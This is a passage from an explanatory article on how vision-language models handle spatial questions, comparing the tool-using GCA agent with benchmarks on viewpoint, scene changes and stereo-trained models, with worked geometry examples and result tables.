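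d = p − s = (1 − 2, 3 − 5) = (−1, −2).

It then rotates the result into the viewer's axes:

right = d · r = (−1)(−0.8) + (−2)(−0.6) = 2

front = d · f = (−1)(0.6) + (−2)(−0.8) = 1.

Both numbers are positive, so the table is in front of the sitter and to their right. In the photograph it appears to the left of the sofa.

The next table repeats the calculation with three wrong viewer directions.

| Viewer direction used | Right | Front | Answer |
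|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (0.6, −0.8) | 2.0 | 1.0 | front right |
| Back of the sofa taken for its front: (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.0 | −1.0 | back left |
| Camera's direction: (0, 1) | −1.0 | −2.0 | back left |
| 30 degrees too far to the sitter's left: (0.92, −0.39) | 2.2 | −0.1 | back right |

The arithmetic is correct in all four rows, but three of the answers are wrong. Even a moderate error in the viewer's direction can change the answer. The table is 63 degrees to the right of straight ahead, so turning the viewer 27 degrees too far to the left is enough to put the table behind the viewer instead of in front.

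The distance to the table is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2 metres, whichever way the sitter faces. But the computed distance depends on the scale of the reconstruction, and VGGT's output is not in metres, so when a question asks for metres, GCA uses a second depth model to estimate a conversion factor. If that factor is 10% too large, the computed distance is 2.5 metres, but left and right stay the same because multiplying a coordinate by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

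Shared coordinates also help with counting. In another example from the paper, the detector finds two trees in each of two photographs. The code treats two detections as the same tree if their 3D centres almost coincide, so it counts three trees instead of four. Models may have reported too many blocks in BedBench because they counted some blocks twice, which a check like this could prevent.

### What stating the viewpoint adds

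The researchers tested GCA with the open model Qwen3-VL-Thinking on five benchmarks. MindCube-tiny and MMSI-Bench both require combining information from several images. OmniSpatial covers perspective and motion, and SPBench covers distances, sizes and directions. SpatialLadder is a VLM trained on spatial questions, and TIGeR is an agent trained to use geometric tools. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

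| System | MMSI-Bench | MindCube-tiny | OmniSpatial (two categories) | SPBench | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking alone | 32.6 | 47.3 | 51.0 | 54.1 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 36.9 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 56.3 | 86.3 |
| SpatialLadder | 25.4 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| TIGeR | 27.8 | 28.3 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 84.5 |
| GCA | 47.6 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 86.9 |

GCA gained 14 to 17 points over its own VLM on the first three benchmarks but only 0.1 on CV-Bench, whose questions are about single images and mostly need no change of viewpoint. On the 3D half of CV-Bench, it scored almost two points below the VLM. SpatialLadder had the highest score on SPBench, but its training data comes from the same source as that benchmark.

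The gain also depends on the VLM. On MMSI-Bench, GCA raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 36.9% to 55.0%, but raised GPT-4o's by only about a fifth from 30.3%. These models are older, and newer ones may gain less, as GPT-5.4 did with S-Agent's tools.

The researchers tested which parts of GCA matter by removing or replacing them one at a time. The scores are for MMSI-Bench, where guessing gives 25%. The "Full tools" setup includes a library of tested geometric formulas, which the system adds to the prompt when the model writes code. This setup also lets the VLM inspect what the tools return.

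| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| VLM alone | 32.6 |
| VLM alone, with written viewpoint and objective | 33.5 |
| Basic tools | 36.8 |
| Full tools | 40.1 |
| Full tools, with a reminder to consider viewpoint and objective | 41.9 |
| Full tools, with written objective only | 41.0 |
| Full tools, with written viewpoint only | 46.4 |
| Full tools, with both (GCA) | 47.6 |
| Full tools, with both written by a person | 49.5 |

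Writing down the viewpoint helps very little without tools, because the VLM still has to infer how the scene looks from there. Tools without a written viewpoint add 7.5 points, and the full combination adds 15. The viewpoint matters much more than the objective, which is usually clear from the question.

GCA takes 104 seconds per question, three times as long as the VLM alone. According to the paper's supplement, the tools take just over one second of that, and the VLM spends the rest writing its statements, plans and code. Over ten runs, GCA's score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, much less than VADAR's on other benchmarks, but individual answers may still have varied from run to run.

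### Where the agent goes wrong

The researchers also analyzed why GCA failed. Misstating the task caused 30% of the failures, and faulty code caused 25%. The vision tools caused 24% (11 percentage points from object orientation, 8 from reconstruction and 5 from detection). The remaining 21% had other causes, such as passing the wrong values between tools or reaching the 15-turn limit.

In answering a question about a top-down view, the VLM made a wrong statement because it took "down" to mean the camera's own "down" instead of the direction of gravity. Another question included the clue that the camera had turned 60 degrees between shots, but VGGT can't read text, so its reconstruction put the cameras in the wrong order. Many of the code errors were missing conversions between coordinate systems. SpaceMCP, by Izhac and colleagues, provides ready-made queries for positions, distances and bearings,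 which leave the model less of this code to write.

The 30% is a share of the failures, not of all questions, so it does not show that the VLM states the task correctly about 70% of the time, as the paper infers. GCA gets 52.4% of MMSI-Bench wrong, so if the analysed failures are typical of that benchmark, wrong statements lead to failure on only about 16% of its questions. Using statements written by a person raised the score by only 1.9 points, which suggests that most of those questions would have failed at a later step too. Because an early mistake can hide a later one, the 8% attributed to reconstruction may be too low.

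GCA's tools handle still images, and the researchers did not test it on VSI-Bench, a benchmark of questions about distances, sizes and layout in indoor videos. The viewpoint in a video can change at every step, so the agent would need a frame of reference that changes over time. VLMs originally scored far below people on VSI-Bench, mainly because they were bad at estimating measurements. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models have narrowed the overall gap but still estimate measurements poorly. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 40.7% on VSI-Bench, and 45.3% after training on the paper's own spatial questions.

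### Did the camera move, or the chair?

Reconstruction looks like a bigger problem when the question depends on small differences. *Same Space or Not* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark led by researchers at Princeton and other universities. It gives a model four views of a computer-generated room, and the model has to find the one in which something has changed. An object may have moved, turned, disappeared, swapped places with another or changed in appearance, or the whole room may be mirrored.

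People chose correctly 83.3% of the time. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six VLMs, scored 39.7%, and the others scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Models can score below chance because many questions include an unchanged view that looks different, such as one with an object out of frame. GPT-6 Astra Pro found 92% of the swaps but only 27% of the moved objects and 7% of the turned ones.

A moved object is hard to identify because moving the camera also shifts objects in the picture. Suppose a lamp is 4 metres away and the camera moves half a metre to the right. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lamp that stays in place shifts to the left by

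1,000 × 0.5 / 4 = 125 pixels.

Without knowing how the camera moved, a model can't tell this from a still camera and a lamp that moved half a metre.

Cao and colleagues tried several kinds of help on 100 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Help | All 100 | Moved objects (20) | Turned objects (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 10 | 11 |
| Advice on comparing views | 40 | 20 | 17 |
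| Advice and a list of possible changes | 48 | 25 | 22 |
| 3D reconstruction by the model | 47 | 15 | 17 |
| Advice and the true camera data | 61 | 70 | 39 |

The rise from 24% to 47% probably overstates the benefit of reconstruction. Cao and colleagues picked the questions so that exactly 24 of the model's earlier answers were right, well below its average of 39.7%, and reused those answers as the 24% baseline. Asking the model the same questions again without reconstruction would probably have given a higher score. Reconstruction also ran at the highest reasoning effort, yet it did no better than a prompt with advice and a list of possible changes.

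The true camera data gives a cleaner comparison, because the prompt contained the same advice with and without it. The data added 21 points overall and 50 on moved objects, so recovering the cameras' positions seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Even with the true data, the model missed most of the turned objects, and only 48% of its answers were both correct and backed by valid evidence.

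These results don't show how well GCA's tools would do on the benchmark, because GPT-6 Astra had to write its own reconstruction program and could not download pretrained networks such as VGGT. The benchmark's questions also need more precision than many of GCA's. In the invented room, the answer "front right" stays correct even if the table's estimated position is off by half a metre, but an error that size would hide a half-metre move of the table.

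Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 201 questions about rooms it had not seen. Accuracy rose from 21.9% to 33.3% when the model trained on the answers alone, and to 41.8% when the training texts also explained what had changed. Accuracy on turned objects reached 58.2%. As in BedBench, the gain came without changing the vision encoder.

But the fine-tuned model is unreliable. When Cao and colleagues showed it the four views in four different orders, its average accuracy was 38.9%, and it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in all four orders. A program that compares 3D coordinates would give the same answer for every order, as long as the order didn't affect its reconstruction.

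### Moving the furniture

SpaceCast-Bench has 3,862 questions based on photographs from 182 scanned real rooms. Some describe a change that the model is never shown, such as moving or removing one object or rotating the whole layout, and the model must answer a question about the result. Others are about the room as it is.

If the table in the invented room moves 3 metres to the sitter's left, its right coordinate goes from 2 to −1, and the answer changes from "front right" to "front left". If a lamp stands on the table, the code must move the lamp too. The program that generates SpaceCast-Bench's answers records which objects move together, updates their positions and recomputes each relation. A program with the same data could answer the questions almost by definition, as with CLEVR.

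People scored 87.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of 21 models, scored 58.0%. Gemini did much worse when a single object changed (45.3%) than when nothing changed (67.1%) or the whole room rotated (69.4%). Qwen3-VL-4B got 16.2% of directions right from an object's viewpoint, compared with 39.3% from the camera's viewpoint.

Li and colleagues then gave six of the models the room's true 3D data as text. Accuracy rose by 30.7 points on average for the commercial models and by 10.9 for the general open ones. These models could apply much of the change themselves once they had the geometry, so recovering the geometry from the photographs was a main obstacle for them. Models specially trained on spatial tasks lost 3.3 points, perhaps because their training had not included such text.

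Pictures of the result helped much less. Li and colleagues had image generators draw the room after the change, but the pictures often lacked objects or distorted them. Of the wrong answers they checked, 80.3% involved a faulty picture with one generator and 38.3% did with a better one.

Training on similar questions from other rooms raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on the benchmark from 34.0% to 65.7%, above the best model without this training. Its VSI-Bench score rose by less than five points, so most of the new skill did not carry over to that test.

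### Training the geometry into the model

A VLM can learn to estimate geometry itself instead of calling tools. *StereoVLM* (Xu, 2026) trains a model on pairs of pictures from two cameras side by side. The distance between the cameras and their focal length are known, so judging depth takes much less guesswork than it does with ordinary photographs.

An object appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the difference is called its disparity. With focal length F in pixels and a distance B between the cameras,

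depth = F × B / disparity.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 12 centimetres apart, a disparity of 30 pixels gives a depth of 4 metres, and 10 pixels gives 12 metres. Underestimating the disparity by one pixel changes the 4-metre estimate to 4.1 metres and the 12-metre estimate to 13.3, so precision falls quickly with distance.

StereoVLM first learns to match points between the pictures and estimate their disparity. It then learns to combine disparity with the camera data to get depth, and finally to answer questions about objects. Training on disparity carried over to new surroundings much better than training on depth directly, probably because disparity is visible in the pictures, while depth also depends on the cameras.

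The eight-billion-parameter version gets 95.2% of depths right on Xu's own benchmark, Stereo3D-Bench. A depth usually counts as right if it is within about 25% of the true value, which is accurate enough to tell a near chair from a far one but not for exact measurements. On questions about objects, the model scores 67.0 out of 100. The training also raised scores on five other spatial benchmarks by an average of 3.5 points and a robot's success rate at handling objects by 4.3 points.

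Good scores don't prove that a model uses the geometry it has learned. *GeoReader* (2026) reports that setting the geometric vectors of one published model to zero left its accuracy unchanged. *S-Mind* (2026) finds that models fine-tuned on spatial tasks barely combine several views into one scene, even though their scores improved. Xu tested StereoVLM for this problem and found that its performance did depend on valid geometry between the two pictures.

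*Lie Routing Vision Language Models for View-Robust 3D Understanding* (2026) reports that its model kept at least 95.5% of its performance when the researchers added noise to its geometric input or removed 30% of that input. The paper presents this as a sign of robustness, but a model that relied only slightly on the geometry would also keep most of its performance.

Training can help more than tools on a specific kind of task. With a model of only four billion parameters, GeoReader scores 94.3% on MindCube-tiny, compared with 64.2% for GCA. However, GeoReader's model was fine-tuned on spatial questions, while GCA works with VLMs without further training, including commercial ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

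Like other systems that write programs, GCA leaves a record that a person can check and correct, including the direction it used for the sofa's front. A trained model's knowledge is in its weights, which are hard to inspect. StereoVLM doesn't need GCA's chain of separate tools, but it needs matched pictures from two calibrated cameras, so it can't be used on a single existing photograph.
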